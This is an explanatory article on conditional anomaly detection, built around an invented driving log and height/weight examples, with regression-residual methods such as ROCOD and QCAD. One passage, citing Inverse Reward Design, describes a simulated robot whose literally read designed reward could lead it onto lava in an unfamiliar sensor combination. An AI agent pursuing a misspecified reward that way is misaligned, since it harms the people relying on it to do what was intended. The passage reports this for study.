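# Conditional anomalies: detecting when one feature is unusual given another

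## What does it mean for one feature to be unusual given another?

Anomaly detection is the search for cases in data that do not fit an established idea of what is normal. Banks use it to look for stolen cards, network operators to look for intruders, and hospitals to look for patient records that suggest an illness or a recording error. The easiest anomalies to find are extreme values, such as a payment many times larger than any the customer has made before. Conditional anomalies are harder to find because each value is ordinary on its own. For example, cars often travel at motorway speed, and roads are often icy in a cold winter, but a car travelling at motorway speed on an icy road is unusual, and it could not be detected from the speed or the road conditions alone.

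*Flow-CAD* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a recent detection method, counts a record as anomalous when "its behavior is unlikely given its context", whether or not the record is rare overall. "Given" has an exact meaning in probability, which a table of counts can show.

### A made-up driving log

Suppose a car records two features (measured quantities) of its situation at 10,000 moments. Its speed is either fast or slow, and the road surface is dry, icy or flooded.

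| Road surface | Fast | Slow | All speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 3,800 | 5,698 | 9,498 |
| Icy | 2 | 498 | 500 |
| Flooded | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| All surfaces | 3,802 | 6,198 | 10,000 |

The marginal distribution of a feature is how often each of its values occurs, ignoring every other feature. The name comes from the margins of tables like this one, where the totals appear. The bottom row gives the marginal distribution of speed, with 3,802 of 10,000 moments (38%) fast. The right-hand column gives the marginal distribution of the road, with ice at 5% and flooding at 0.02%. Neither fast driving nor ice is rare, so a monitor that checked each feature separately and flagged any value found in fewer than 1% of moments would flag only flooding and miss every fast moment on ice.

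The joint distribution is how often each combination of values occurs. It is the six cells in the body of the table, each divided by 10,000. Fast driving and ice occur together in 2 moments, or 0.02%.

To get a conditional distribution, we keep only the rows where one feature has a particular value, then count how often each value of the other feature occurs in them. Of the 500 icy moments, 2 are fast, so the frequency of fast driving given ice is 0.4%. This is written p(fast | icy) = 0.004, where the vertical bar reads "given". Of the 9,498 dry moments, 3,800 are fast, or 40%, so fast driving is about 100 times as common on dry roads as on icy ones.

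One equation ties the three distributions together. Write x for the feature held fixed and y for the other one:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

For fast driving on ice, the product is 0.05 × 0.004 = 0.0002. A combination can be rare because x is rare, because y is unusual for that x, or both. Slow driving on a flooded road occurs twice in the log, as often as fast driving on ice, but its conditional frequency is 100% because driving was slow both times the road was flooded. A test based only on how rare each combination is would rank the two equally.

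The 0.4% does not follow from the margins. If speed had nothing to do with the road surface, about 38% of the 500 icy moments, or 190, would be fast. Suppose a second log has 190 fast and 310 slow moments on ice, 3,612 fast and 5,886 slow on dry roads, and the same flooded row as the first. Every total matches the first log, but fast driving on ice is now routine. Checking the features one at a time cannot distinguish the two logs, because they differ only in the counts for each combination of speed and surface.

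The flooded row's conditional frequencies, 0% for fast and 100% for slow, call for some caution because they are based on only two moments. A context with few or no examples in the data is a novel context, and counts taken there give little evidence about which behaviour is normal.

### Context features and behaviour features

We can also condition in the other direction. Of the 3,802 fast moments, 2 are icy, so p(icy | fast) is about 0.05%, and one could report that the ice was unusual given the speed. Few people would put it that way, since a driver chooses the speed but not the weather. A person has to decide which feature to treat as the unusual one, because the probabilities don't determine it.

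Song, Wu and colleagues (2007), in *Conditional Anomaly Detection*, made this division the starting point of their method. They had a practical worry about software that flags unusual records for a human analyst. If it reports too many unremarkable cases, the analyst stops using it, and finding the hardest anomalies matters less than making sure the reported ones are interesting. Their remedy was to let the user supply some knowledge about the data. Many data sets contain what they called environmental attributes, whose values no user would take as a sign of trouble in themselves. The software still cannot ignore them, because they change what to expect of the other features. Song and colleagues called those others indicator attributes, and only an odd value there can make a record anomalous. (Their algorithm learns from the data how the indicator attributes depend on the environmental ones.)

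Li and van Leeuwen (2023) point out in *Explainable Contextual Anomaly Detection using Quantile Regression Forests* that later authors mostly call the same two groups contextual and behavioural features. Context features are the ones conditioned on, the x in p(y | x), and behaviour features are the ones judged, the y. In the driving log, the road surface is context and speed is behaviour. A conditional anomaly is a case whose behaviour features are unlikely given its context features.

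Li and van Leeuwen give the example of a system that monitors for forest fires, with records that include latitude, longitude, date and time as well as temperature. A sensor's being unusually far north shouldn't trigger an alarm, but its location still matters because some regions are normally hotter than others. The model therefore uses position and date as context for judging whether the temperature is unusual. Similarly, in the driving log, a detector that treats both features alike flags every flooded moment because floods are rare, without showing how the car behaved during the flood.

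Both the context and the behaviour can include several features. Li and colleagues describe a plant that logs its operating mode together with pressure and temperature. The mode is the context, and each reading can be typical for that mode while the pair of readings is unusual. Checking pressure given the mode, and then temperature given the mode, would miss this for the same reason that checking speed and road surface separately misses fast driving on ice. A conditional test therefore needs to use the joint distribution of all the behaviour features within one context.

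King (2025), in *Contextual Learning for Anomaly Detection in Tabular Data*, similarly criticises deep-learning detectors for usually fitting one distribution to the whole data set, as though every sample followed the same behaviour. On the driving log, such a detector would learn a single notion of normal driving for both dry roads and ice. King instead proposes learning what is normal within each context.

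### Point, contextual and collective anomalies

Most of the literature follows the survey *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009) in sorting anomalies into three kinds. A point anomaly is a single record that is unusual compared with the rest of the data. The survey's example is a card payment far above the customer's normal range, which can be detected from the amount spent alone.

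A contextual anomaly is a record that is odd in one context but would be normal in another. A temperature of 35°F, just above freezing, is normal in winter but very strange in summer. Chandola and colleagues also describe a shopper who usually spends about $100 a week but spends $1,000 in Christmas week. Spending $1,000 in a week in July would be a contextual anomaly, but spending the same amount in Christmas week would not. They note that Song and colleagues call this a "conditional anomaly".

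A collective anomaly is a group of related records that is unusual as a group, even if each record is normal on its own. In a heartbeat trace, a certain low reading is normal, but a long unbroken run of it marks a premature contraction. On a computer, a buffer overflow, a remote login and a file transfer may each be unremarkable on their own, but in that sequence they look like a typical web-based attack. The records must be related to one another, for instance by their order in time. The driving log treats its 10,000 moments as separate, so it cannot contain a collective anomaly. If it kept them in order, an hour of crawling along a dry, empty road could be one.

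Chandola and colleagues point out that a point anomaly or a collective anomaly can also be a contextual one when it is analysed with respect to a context. In card fraud detection, the result can depend on which context is used. Some systems use the person as the context and compare a purchase with the cardholder's own history, while others use the location and compare it with other purchases made at the same place. A large purchase in an expensive shop may be normal for the shop but unusual for the cardholder. Chandola and colleagues say the analyst has to specify the context when setting up the problem, and concede that this is hard in some fields.

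Chandola and colleagues observed in 2009 that the interesting anomalies in most applications were of the complicated kinds, while most work on algorithms dealt with point anomalies. Contextual methods existed mainly for time series and maps, where time or place is the obvious context. In 2023, Li and van Leeuwen still found that methods able to use any feature as context, as the driving log requires, had received little attention.

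### Agents, states and designed rewards

The driving log could come from a self-driving vehicle. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for building systems, called agents, that make a sequence of decisions. At each step, the agent chooses an action using a rule called its policy, and the environment responds. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives robots, drones and cars as examples.

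A state describes the agent's situation at one moment. For a vehicle, it combines location, speed, direction and anything else the designers chose to measure, and the available actions include accelerating and braking. A state is in effect one row of the log, usually with many more columns.

The reward is a single number that the agent receives at each step. The goal, as Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it, is a policy that makes the expected sum of rewards as large as possible:

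V(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here s₀ is the starting state, s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, T is the last step, R is the reward function, and E is the average over everything that might happen under the policy. A person has to write R or choose the procedure that produces it, and the resulting function is the designed reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes it from the intended reward, which would express what the designer wanted in every state. The two can agree in all the situations the designer had in mind and differ elsewhere.

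One of their simulated experiments shows why it would help an agent to detect an unfamiliar combination. A robot with two terrain sensors crosses a grid of grass and dirt towards a target square. On the training maps the sensors always agree. The test maps also contain lava, which registers as grass on one sensor and as target on the other. The robot has seen each reading before but never this pair, so the conditional frequency of "target" on one sensor given "grass" on the other is zero in training. A robot that takes its designed reward literally may head for the lava if the lava is closer than the real target, since the reward was never tested on a map where the sensors disagreed.

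Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that an agent that recognises the pair as unfamiliar could plan cautiously or ask a person what the right answer is. They acknowledge that caution has a drawback. An unfamiliar combination is not necessarily bad, so a robot that avoids whatever it has not met before would avoid lava but also a giant pot of gold.

A bad combination can also look normal to a conditional test. In April 2026 an empty Waymo driverless taxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, the car detected the water, slowed down and carried on. The flood swept it away, and nobody was hurt, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because on faster roads they might slow without stopping for a flooded lane. As an interim fix,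 it kept its cars away from times and places where they were more likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. The filing gives no cause, so the case is not evidence about rewards or training. But both flooded moments at the bottom of the driving log are slow ones, so a detector built on that log would have treated a slow car entering floodwater as normal.

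## How does this differ from asking whether the whole state is rare?

A search for joint anomalies looks for cases whose whole combination of values is rare for any reason, so it would return both fast driving on ice and slow driving on a flooded road. The thesis *Adaptive graph-based algorithms for conditional anomaly detection and semi-supervised learning* (2026) notes that most existing methods are unconditional in this sense and look for outliers across all attributes at once. King describes the usual method, which is to estimate p(x, y) from normal data, score each new record by −log p(x, y), and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a fixed threshold, such as the highest score in the training data.

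### Splitting the score

Taking logarithms of p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) turns the product into a sum:

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y | x)

The first term on the right measures the rarity of the context, and the second measures how surprising the behaviour is in that context. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A certain event scores 0 bits, and each halving of the probability adds one, so an event with probability 1/8 scores 3. These are the scores for the driving log, in bits and rounded:

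| Moment | Count | Rarity of the surface | Surprise of the speed | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, slow | 5,698 | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Dry, fast | 3,800 | 0.07 | 1.32 | 1.40 |
| Icy, slow | 498 | 4.32 | 0.01 | 4.33 |
| Icy, fast | 2 | 4.32 | 7.97 | 12.29 |
| Flooded, slow | 2 | 12.29 | 0.00 | 12.29 |

About two thirds of the joint score for fast driving on ice comes from the speed. The score for slow driving on a flooded road comes entirely from the flood, although two moments are too few to trust that the speed contributes nothing. A conditional test measures only how surprising the speed is given the road conditions, and by that measure fast driving on ice scores far higher than anything else in the log.

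The two scores also rank more ordinary cases differently. Slow driving on ice has a joint score three times that of fast driving on a dry road, because icy roads are less common than dry ones. But slow driving on ice has a lower conditional score than fast driving on a dry road, because nearly everyone slows down on ice.

### Four cases

A context can be common or rare, and the behaviour in it can be expected or unexpected, which gives four combinations.

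| | Expected behaviour | Unexpected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Common context | Slow on a dry road: neither test raises an alarm | Fast on ice: the conditional test raises an alarm, and the joint test does if its threshold is low enough |
| Rare context | Slow on a flooded road: only the joint test raises an alarm | Fast on a flooded road: both tests should raise an alarm |

Ice counts as common here because 500 moments are enough to show how people drive on it. The log has no example of fast driving on a flooded road, so that entry describes what the tests should do with better data.

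When the features take discrete values, as in the log, the rarity of the context is never negative, so the joint score is never lower than the surprise of the behaviour. A joint test with a low enough threshold will therefore catch every conditional anomaly, but it can also flag many other moments. Suppose the log recorded the street instead of the road surface, and the car passed through 5,000 streets twice each. The street alone would add 12.29 bits to every moment's joint score. A threshold of 12 bits, which flags 4 moments in the original log, would flag all 10,000.

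Ebtekar, Wang and Janzing (2025), in *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation*, point out that −log p is not calibrated in general, because there may be so many improbable cases that meeting one is quite likely. They correct for this by subtracting the length, in bits, of the shortest description of the case. Specifying which of 5,000 streets the car was on takes about 12 bits, so an ordinary street scores near zero. Because "flooded" is a short description for something so improbable, it keeps a high score. The shortest description cannot be computed in general, so this score serves as a standard for judging practical scores, not as a replacement for them.

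In *What's Strange About Recent Events (WSARE)*, Wong, Moore and colleagues (2005) worried about false alarms caused by rare contexts. They wanted to spot disease outbreaks early from emergency department records, which list each patient's age, sex, symptoms, home area and time of arrival. They argued that a standard detector would flag a patient over a hundred years old from a sparsely populated part of the city, though such cases are "not at all indicative of a disease outbreak". The patient's age and address are unusual, but the symptoms may not be.

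Their remedy was to look for groups whose share of recent cases had jumped compared with an earlier baseline, rather than to run a conditional test on single patients. In one illustration, 6 of 46 recent patients (13%) lived in the north-west of the city, against 5% in the baseline. Later versions of their algorithm do use conditioning to build the baseline, which they match to the current day on attributes that account for seasonal and day-of-week effects.

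*Wisdom of the Contexts* (2021), a paper on learning which contexts to use, states that a detector should ignore an object that deviates only in its contextual attributes. That is right for the hundred-year-old patient, but a driver would want to know about a flood. In *Out of Context* (2026), Wilkinghoff, Madan and colleagues argue for conditional detection but allow that a change in the context may itself be an anomaly, and they suggest checking for anomalies at more than one level. A simple way to do this is to keep the identity's two terms as separate numbers and act on each differently.

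### A worked example with height and weight

The split also works for continuous measurements, where p is a density. Density values are hard to compare between contexts with different spreads, so distances are easier to use. Li and van Leeuwen plot people's heights and weights, and one person lies far from everyone else. Methods that look for distant or isolated points flag this person. But the person's weight is about right for their height, so this is a false alarm if the aim is to find people who are over- or underweight.

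For example, in an invented population, height x and weight y follow a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Both are standardised, so 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it, and their correlation is 0.9. The expected weight of a person of height x is then 0.9x. Weights at that height scatter around this value with a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, or a standard deviation of 0.436. The residual, y − 0.9x, is the observed weight minus the expected weight.

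The Mahalanobis distance D measures how far a point lies from the centre of the data, allowing for the spread of each feature and the correlation between them. For these two features its square is

D² = (x² − 1.8xy + y²) / 0.19 = x² + (y − 0.9x)² / 0.19

The right-hand version is the same identity, apart from a constant and a factor of two. Its first term depends only on the height, and its second is the square of the residual measured in conditional standard deviations.

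A very tall person at (3.5, 3.15) has the weight we would expect for their height, 0.9 × 3.5 = 3.15, so the residual is zero and D² is 3.5² = 12.25. The joint p-value, the share of the population at least this far from the centre, is e^(−12.25/2), or about 0.002. A person at (0, 1.31) has average height, and their weight is unremarkable by itself, since 19% of the population is at least that far from the average weight. Given their height, though, it is 1.31 / 0.436 = 3.0 standard deviations from what we would expect, which happens to fewer than 3 people in 1,000. But D² is only 9.03 and the joint p-value is 0.011, so this person's overall state is less rare than the tall person's.

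A joint test that raises an alarm at 1% therefore flags the tall person with a normal weight and passes the person whose weight is odd. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) uses a 2.5% level for such distances, and at that level the test flags both people.

King compares joint and conditional detection using the law of total variance, which splits the variance of the behaviour into a part within contexts and a part between them. In the example above, the total variance of 1 splits into 0.19 within a given height and 0.81 between heights, so a weight is judged against a much smaller variance when it is compared only with other people of the same height. King concludes that a joint detector has to cope with both parts. This is true of a detector that looks at weight alone or fits the dependence badly, but not of the distance above, which already divides the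 squared residual by 0.19. That distance is at a disadvantage to a conditional test because it adds x².

### Leverage points and vertical outliers

Statisticians who fit regression lines draw the same distinction because they worry about which points could spoil the fit. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst, 2008) sorts data points into four types. A regular observation has an ordinary x and lies near the line. A vertical outlier has an ordinary x but a y that departs from the pattern. A leverage point has an outlying x, which lets it pull strongly on the fitted line. It is a good leverage point if its y follows the pattern of the majority and a bad one if it does not. In the invented population, the very tall person is a good leverage point and the person of average height is a vertical outlier.

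Rousseeuw and van Zomeren (1990) proposed a plot that separates all four by showing the residual on one axis and the distance of x from the bulk of the data on the other. Rousseeuw and Hubert draw its boundaries at 2.5 standard deviations for the residual and, for x, at the distance that 97.5% of Gaussian cases fall within, which is 2.24 when there is one context feature. The tall person, with a distance of 3.5 and a residual of 0, is a good leverage point. The person with the odd weight, with a distance of 0 and a residual of 3.0, is a vertical outlier. The plot shows the identity's two terms separately instead of adding them.

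Rousseeuw and Hubert give the example of a cluster of 47 stars, where light intensity is predicted from surface temperature. Four giant stars are bad leverage points. Another star is a good leverage point because its temperature is an outlier but its light intensity follows the trend. Rousseeuw and Hubert stress that the giants are correct observations of a different population, and that good leverage points make the fit more accurate. An analyst who deleted every jointly rare star before fitting would lose some of the most useful data. The plot depends on a fit that the outliers haven't distorted. On a standard test set of 21 records with three context features, it showed one vertical outlier, three bad leverage points and one good one, while the same plot based on ordinary least squares showed none of them.

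### Dilution by ordinary features

A joint score gets worse at finding a conditional anomaly as the number of ordinary features grows. The person of average height whose weight is 3 conditional standard deviations out has a D² of 9.03 and a joint p-value of 0.011. If the record gains 20 more context features, all standardised and unrelated to weight or to one another, typical values will add about 20 to D², because the average squared value of a standardised feature is 1. D² rises to 29.03, but the population average for 22 features is 22, so the joint p-value rises to 0.14, which means about one normal person in seven scores at least as high.

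The residual is still 3 standard deviations, so the conditional test still gives a p-value below 0.003. The joint test now raises an alarm at the 1% level only if the weight is about 4.5 conditional standard deviations from its conditional mean, up from 3.03 before.

Adding up the scores of the separate features without adjusting for their number doesn't solve this problem. *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (2019) explains that a system with many components would then always have a high score. Suppose 20 independent components each have a p-value of 0.37, which is ordinary and gives a score of 1 in natural logarithms. The scores add up to 20. For a single event, a score of 20 means a probability of about 2 in a billion, but 47% of normal cases have a sum at least that large. The analyst therefore has to correct for the number of components, and that correction hides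 one odd component among many ordinary ones.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, met this effect in image classifiers. They took a network trained on one collection of photographs, CIFAR-100, and used the Mahalanobis distance of its internal features to pick out photographs from a similar collection, CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar photographs lay clearly further out along the 120 directions in which the features varied most. In the remaining directions both collections lay equally far out, and those directions made up much of the total. The distance separated the collections with an AUROC of 75.0%. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores above a randomly chosen normal case, so 50% is chance.)

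Ren and colleagues then subtracted a background distance, the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training photographs regardless of class. This nearly cancelled the contribution of the uninformative directions, and the AUROC rose to 81.1%. In a simulation where only one feature carried any information, the same subtraction raised it from 83.1% to 100%. But with an image model first trained on other data and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the plain distance did slightly better, at 94.4% against 93.1%. They conjecture that fine-tuning had left few uninformative features to cancel.

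### Which way to condition

The joint probability also factors as p(y) × p(x | y), with speed as the context and the road surface as the behaviour. Both rare combinations still total 12.29 bits, but the parts change. Fast driving scores 1.40 bits, and ice given fast driving scores 10.89, because p(icy | fast) is about 0.0005, whereas p(fast | icy) was 0.004. Slow driving scores 0.69 bits, and a flood given slow driving scores 11.60. Testing the road given the speed would therefore rank the flooded moments above fast driving on ice, bringing back the false alarm that conditioning on the road was meant to remove.

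One measure comes out the same in both directions. It compares the observed count of a combination with the count we would expect if the features were unrelated. For fast driving on ice those counts are 2 and about 190, so the ratio is roughly 0.01. In symbols,

p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) = p(y | x) / p(y) = p(x | y) / p(x)

Fast driving is about 95 times less common on ice than overall, and ice is likewise about 95 times less common during fast driving. The expected number of slow flooded moments is 1.2 and the observed number is 2, which is not alarming. The relative distance in Ren and colleagues has the same form, with the image's class in place of the road surface.

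The ratio can't replace a conditional test, though. Suppose the car reversed down the carriageway in one moment out of 1,000 on every kind of surface. The ratio for reversing on ice would be 1, but p(reversing | icy) would be 0.001, so a conditional test could still flag it. The ratio measures only the mismatch between the features, while the conditional score also includes how rare the behaviour is overall. The ratio is also unreliable when the expected count is tiny. The log has no fast moments on flooded roads, so the ratio is zero, the most extreme value possible, even though only 0.76 such moments were expected.

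Knowing which feature causes the other can help in choosing which to condition on. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that when x causes y, their description-length score for the pair equals the score of x plus the score of y given x, up to a constant. They assume that whatever produces x and whatever turns x into y are separate mechanisms, so that knowing one would not help to describe the other. An anomaly in the pair can then be traced to the mechanism that behaved unusually. In the driving log, the weather produces the ice and the driver responds to it, so a flood is an anomaly in the weather, and fast driving on ice is an anomaly in the driver's response. The result doesn't help when nobody knows which feature causes which, or when a third factor drives both. It also applies only to their own score, and they point out that an arbitrary joint outlier score need not split this way.

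### If the joint model were perfect

A perfect model of the joint distribution contains every conditional distribution, since dividing any entry in the table of joint frequencies by its row total gives the conditional frequency. But the joint score does not use that division, so even a perfect joint model does not make conditional tests unnecessary. In the driving log, the frequencies are exact, and both rare combinations still score 12.29 bits. No threshold on that score, or on any rescaling of it, can separate them. Separating them requires the row total, and a detector that uses the total to calculate the surprise of the speed is performing a conditional test.

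Wilkinghoff and colleagues answer a related objection, that a large enough generative model will learn the role of context by itself. They reply that a model can estimate the overall distribution accurately and still fail to tell a change of context from a real anomaly, and that extra capacity doesn't help while the training objective remains unconditional. Their reply is convincing for their main target, a model that pools observations from every context without recording which context each came from. Such a model would learn only that 38% of moments are fast. The reply is weaker for a model that receives the context as an input, since that model can learn how speed depends on the surface, and the fault then lies in the score computed from it.

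They also reject the shortcut of scoring an observation under every possible context and keeping the lowest or highest result. In the driving log, taking the lowest score would miss fast driving on ice, because fast driving is normal on dry roads, and taking the highest would flag fast driving on a dry road, because it would be strange on ice.

A joint model has to learn how often each context occurs, and King notes that this is very hard when the context has a great many possible values, as a user ID does. In favor of modeling only the conditional, King cites the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's principle that one should not solve a more general problem than the task requires. However, in the comparisons of classifiers that King draws on, joint models can do better when data are scarce, and conditional models typically overtake them as the data grow.

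The joint model also supplies p(x), which a conditional model does not, so only the joint model shows how rare a flood is.

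## How do regression residuals find such anomalies?

The driving log has only two speeds and three road surfaces, so counting how often each speed occurs on each surface is enough. With continuous measurements, few records share exactly the same context, so there is little to count. Regression instead assumes that similar contexts lead to similar behaviour. The model predicts the behaviour feature from the context features, and the residual measures how far a record departs from that prediction.

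### Fit, subtract, divide, compare

Suppose the car also measures the grip of the road, from 1 for sheet ice to 9 for dry tarmac, and records nine moments.

| Grip | Speed (mph) | Predicted speed | Residual | Standardised residual | Leave-one-out residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 33.1 | −7.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| 2 | 55 | 36.8 | 18.2 | 2.6 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 34 | 40.4 | −6.4 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
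| 4 | 41 | 44.1 | −3.1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 44 | 47.8 | −3.8 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 51 | 51.4 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 7 | 54 | 55.1 | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 8 | 61 | 58.8 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 9 | 64 | 62.4 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Least squares fits the straight line that predicts speed from grip with the smallest sum of squared residuals, which here is speed = 29.4 + 3.67 × grip. Each residual is the actual speed minus the predicted speed. At grip 2 the car was going 55 mph and the line predicts 36.8 mph, so the residual is 18.2 mph. A speed of 55 mph is ordinary by itself, since the car went faster in two of the other moments.

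Step three is to divide by the expected spread, because 18 mph is a large error only if speeds usually stay close to the line. The spread, s, is the square root of the sum of squared residuals divided by n − 2, where n is the number of records and 2 is the number of quantities in the line (its slope and its intercept). Here s is 8.08 mph. The standardised residual is

r = e / (s √(1 − h)), where h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²

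In this formula, e is the residual, x is the grip and x̄ is the average grip. The leverage h is the record's pull on the line, which grows as its grip moves away from the average. This pull shrinks the record's own residual, and dividing by √(1 − h) corrects for that. For the moment at grip 2, h is 0.26 and r is 2.6.

Step four is to compare the result with a threshold. The threshold can be a fixed number, such as 3, or come from the scores of records known to be normal. In *XION* (2026), a study of attacks on computer networks, the threshold is the 90th percentile of the scores on harmless traffic, so about one harmless case in ten raises an alarm.

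The moment at grip 2 doesn't reach a threshold of 3. In fact, no standardised residual can exceed √(n − 2), which is 2.65 for nine records, however fast the car goes. The fast moment pulls the line upwards and also inflates the spread that the test judges it by. The leave-one-out residual, which statisticians also call the studentised residual, removes both effects by fitting the line and the spread to the other eight records:

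t = e / (s₋ √(1 − h)), where s₋² = (Σeⱼ² − e²/(1 − h)) / (n − 3)

Here s₋ is the spread of the residuals without the record in question, and the formula gives it without a second fit. The line through the other eight moments predicts 30.3 mph at grip 2, and their spread around that line is 1.12 mph, so t is 19.0.

A moment the car records after the fit cannot have distorted the line. The divisor for its residual is s √(1 + h), because the uncertainty of the line adds to the ordinary scatter of speeds.

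### Unequal spread

Dividing by a single s assumes that behaviour is equally variable in every context. Suppose drivers' speeds scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of 3 mph on ice and 12 mph on dry roads, and the log has equal numbers of both. The pooled standard deviation is then 8.7 mph. A driver going 12 mph above the prediction is 4 standard deviations out compared with other drivers on ice, but scores 1.4. A driver going 25 mph above the prediction is 2.1 standard deviations out compared with other drivers on dry roads, but scores 2.9, so the pooled test ranks the less unusual driver as more anomalous.

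The remedy is a second model that predicts the spread from the context. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *uLEAD-TabPFN*, train a small neural network to predict the variance σ² by minimising the average of

e²/σ² + log σ²

The first part of the loss pushes σ² up wherever residuals are large, and the second part stops the network from predicting a huge variance everywhere. For a single residual, the loss is lowest at σ² = e², so over many similar contexts the prediction settles near the average squared residual. The score is each squared residual divided by its predicted variance.

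Lu and colleagues also ran their detector without this step. Over 57 data sets, the average AUROC fell slightly, from 80.8% to 79.2%. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when real anomalies are nearer the top of the detector's list, fell further, from 55.1% to 49.5%. On a data set of diseased trees in remote-sensing images, the AUROC fell from 97.5% to 87%. They trained only on normal records. With anomalies in the training data, the network could learn to predict a wide spread in the contexts where those anomalies occurred.

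### Outliers that pull the fit

The leave-one-out method removes only one record at a time, so it can fail when there are two anomalies, a problem statisticians call masking. Suppose the car was also doing 55 mph at grip 1. The leave-one-out residuals of the two fast moments are then only 1.8 and 1.2, because whichever one we leave out, the other still pulls the fitted line up. The largest residual in size, −2.0, is for the normal moment at grip 3.

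Robust regression avoids this problem. Least trimmed squares, for example, searches for the subset of records that a line fits best and ignores the rest. If we let it drop two of the nine records, it fits the other seven with a spread of 1.2 mph and predicts 24.9 mph at grip 1 and 29.9 mph at grip 2. The two fast moments now have residuals of 30 and 25 mph. The user has to guess how many records to drop.

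*Dependency-based Anomaly Detection* (2020), which sets out a general framework for residual methods, recommends bagged regression trees instead. Bagging fits many trees, each to a random resample of the data, and averages their predictions. A resample may contain fewer anomalies and may break up a cluster of them, and averaging reduces the errors of single trees. But a standard resample includes each record about 63% of the time, so bagging weakens an anomaly's influence without removing it. The framework also allows taking the median of the trees' predictions instead of the mean. To scale the residuals, it recommends subtracting their median and dividing by their average absolute deviation, because extreme values affect these less than the mean and standard deviation.

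### Two modes

Suppose half of all drivers on ice have winter tyres and drive at about 40 mph, and the other half drive at about 10 mph, with a standard deviation of 2 mph in each group. The average speed on ice is 25 mph, so a car doing 25 mph has a residual of zero and gets the lowest possible anomaly score, although almost nobody drives at that speed. The overall standard deviation is 15.1 mph, so a car doing 55 mph scores only 2.0, even though it is 15 mph faster than the typical driver with winter tyres.

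Li and van Leeuwen point out that the mean, even with the standard deviation, cannot describe a distribution with several modes (separate peaks). One remedy is to find the missing context feature. If the log recorded tyre type, each type would have a single peak and residuals would find anomalies again. When nobody knows what separates the groups, the detector has to estimate the shape of the conditional distribution.

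### ROCOD: a regression blended with neighbours

A straight line may fit well overall but poorly in some regions of the context. A detector can instead compare each record only with those in similar contexts, but a record in an unusual context may have few or none. Liang and Parthasarathy (2016), in *Robust Contextual Outlier Detection*, illustrate this problem with cardholders' incomes and transaction sizes. Two cardholders have unusual incomes but spend about what the general trend predicts. An earlier detector by Song and colleagues rated both as far more anomalous than three other cardholders whose spending broke the trend.

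Their method, ROCOD, makes two predictions of the behaviour. The local prediction is the average behaviour of the record's neighbours, which are all the records whose context features are similar enough to its own. The global prediction comes from a regression on the whole data set. ROCOD blends the two:

prediction = λ × local + (1 − λ) × global, where λ = √(number of neighbours) / √(largest number of neighbours of any record)

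For example, if a moment has 25 neighbours and the moment with the most neighbours in the log has 400, λ is √25/√400, or 0.25. If the neighbours average 30 mph and the regression predicts 22, the blended prediction is 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 22 = 24 mph. A record with no neighbours gets the regression alone, which relies on the trend continuing into that record's context. An average over many neighbours follows local patterns that the regression misses, but an average over a few is noisy, so the average gets more weight as the number of neighbours grows. On all six data sets that Liang and Parthasarathy tried, blending the neighbour average with a regression tree gave at least as large an area under the precision-recall curve as either method alone.

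When there are several behaviour features, ROCOD weights each feature's residual by R², the share of that feature's variance that the predictions account for over the whole data set. If R² is negative, the weight is zero. For the nine moments above, the straight line has an R² of 0.64. The anomaly score is the square root of the sum of the squared weighted residuals.

ROCOD improves the prediction but doesn't solve two of the earlier problems. Its weights are the same in every context, so they can't correct for speeds that vary more on dry roads than on ice. Both of its predictions are averages, so a car doing 25 mph on ice, between the speeds of the two groups of drivers, would still look normal.

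ROCOD's neighbours also need to be chosen with care. Liang and Parthasarathy use cosine similarity, which compares the proportions among the context features and ignores their size. If income were the only context feature, every cardholder would be a neighbour of every other, so Liang and Parthasarathy's example needs a different measure. Li and van Leeuwen found ROCOD sensitive to the similarity threshold.

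### QCAD: percentiles in place of the mean

Li and van Leeuwen's method, QCAD, estimates the percentiles of the behaviour in each context. For each record, it first collects a reference group of the records with the most similar contexts, which is half of the data or 500 records, whichever is smaller. It measures similarity with Gower's distance, which averages the differences between two records over the context features. The difference is the gap between the two values divided by the feature's range for a numerical feature, and 0 for a match or 1 for a mismatch for a categorical one.

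QCAD then fits a quantile regression forest to the reference group for each behaviour feature. A forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which groups similar records into leaves by testing their context, such as whether the grip is below 4. An ordinary regression forest needs only the average behaviour in each leaf, but a quantile regression forest keeps every record. To judge a moment, the forest finds its leaf in each tree and gives every training record in that leaf a weight of 1 divided by the number of records there. It then averages each record's weight over all the trees. With two trees, a record that shares a leaf of 4 with the moment in one tree and a leaf of 5 in the other has an average weight of (1/4 + 1/5)/2 = 0.225. The weights of all the records add up to 1, so the total weight of the records with speeds up to 30 mph estimates the probability of a speed up to 30 mph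 in that context. Doing the same for every speed gives the conditional distribution and its percentiles.

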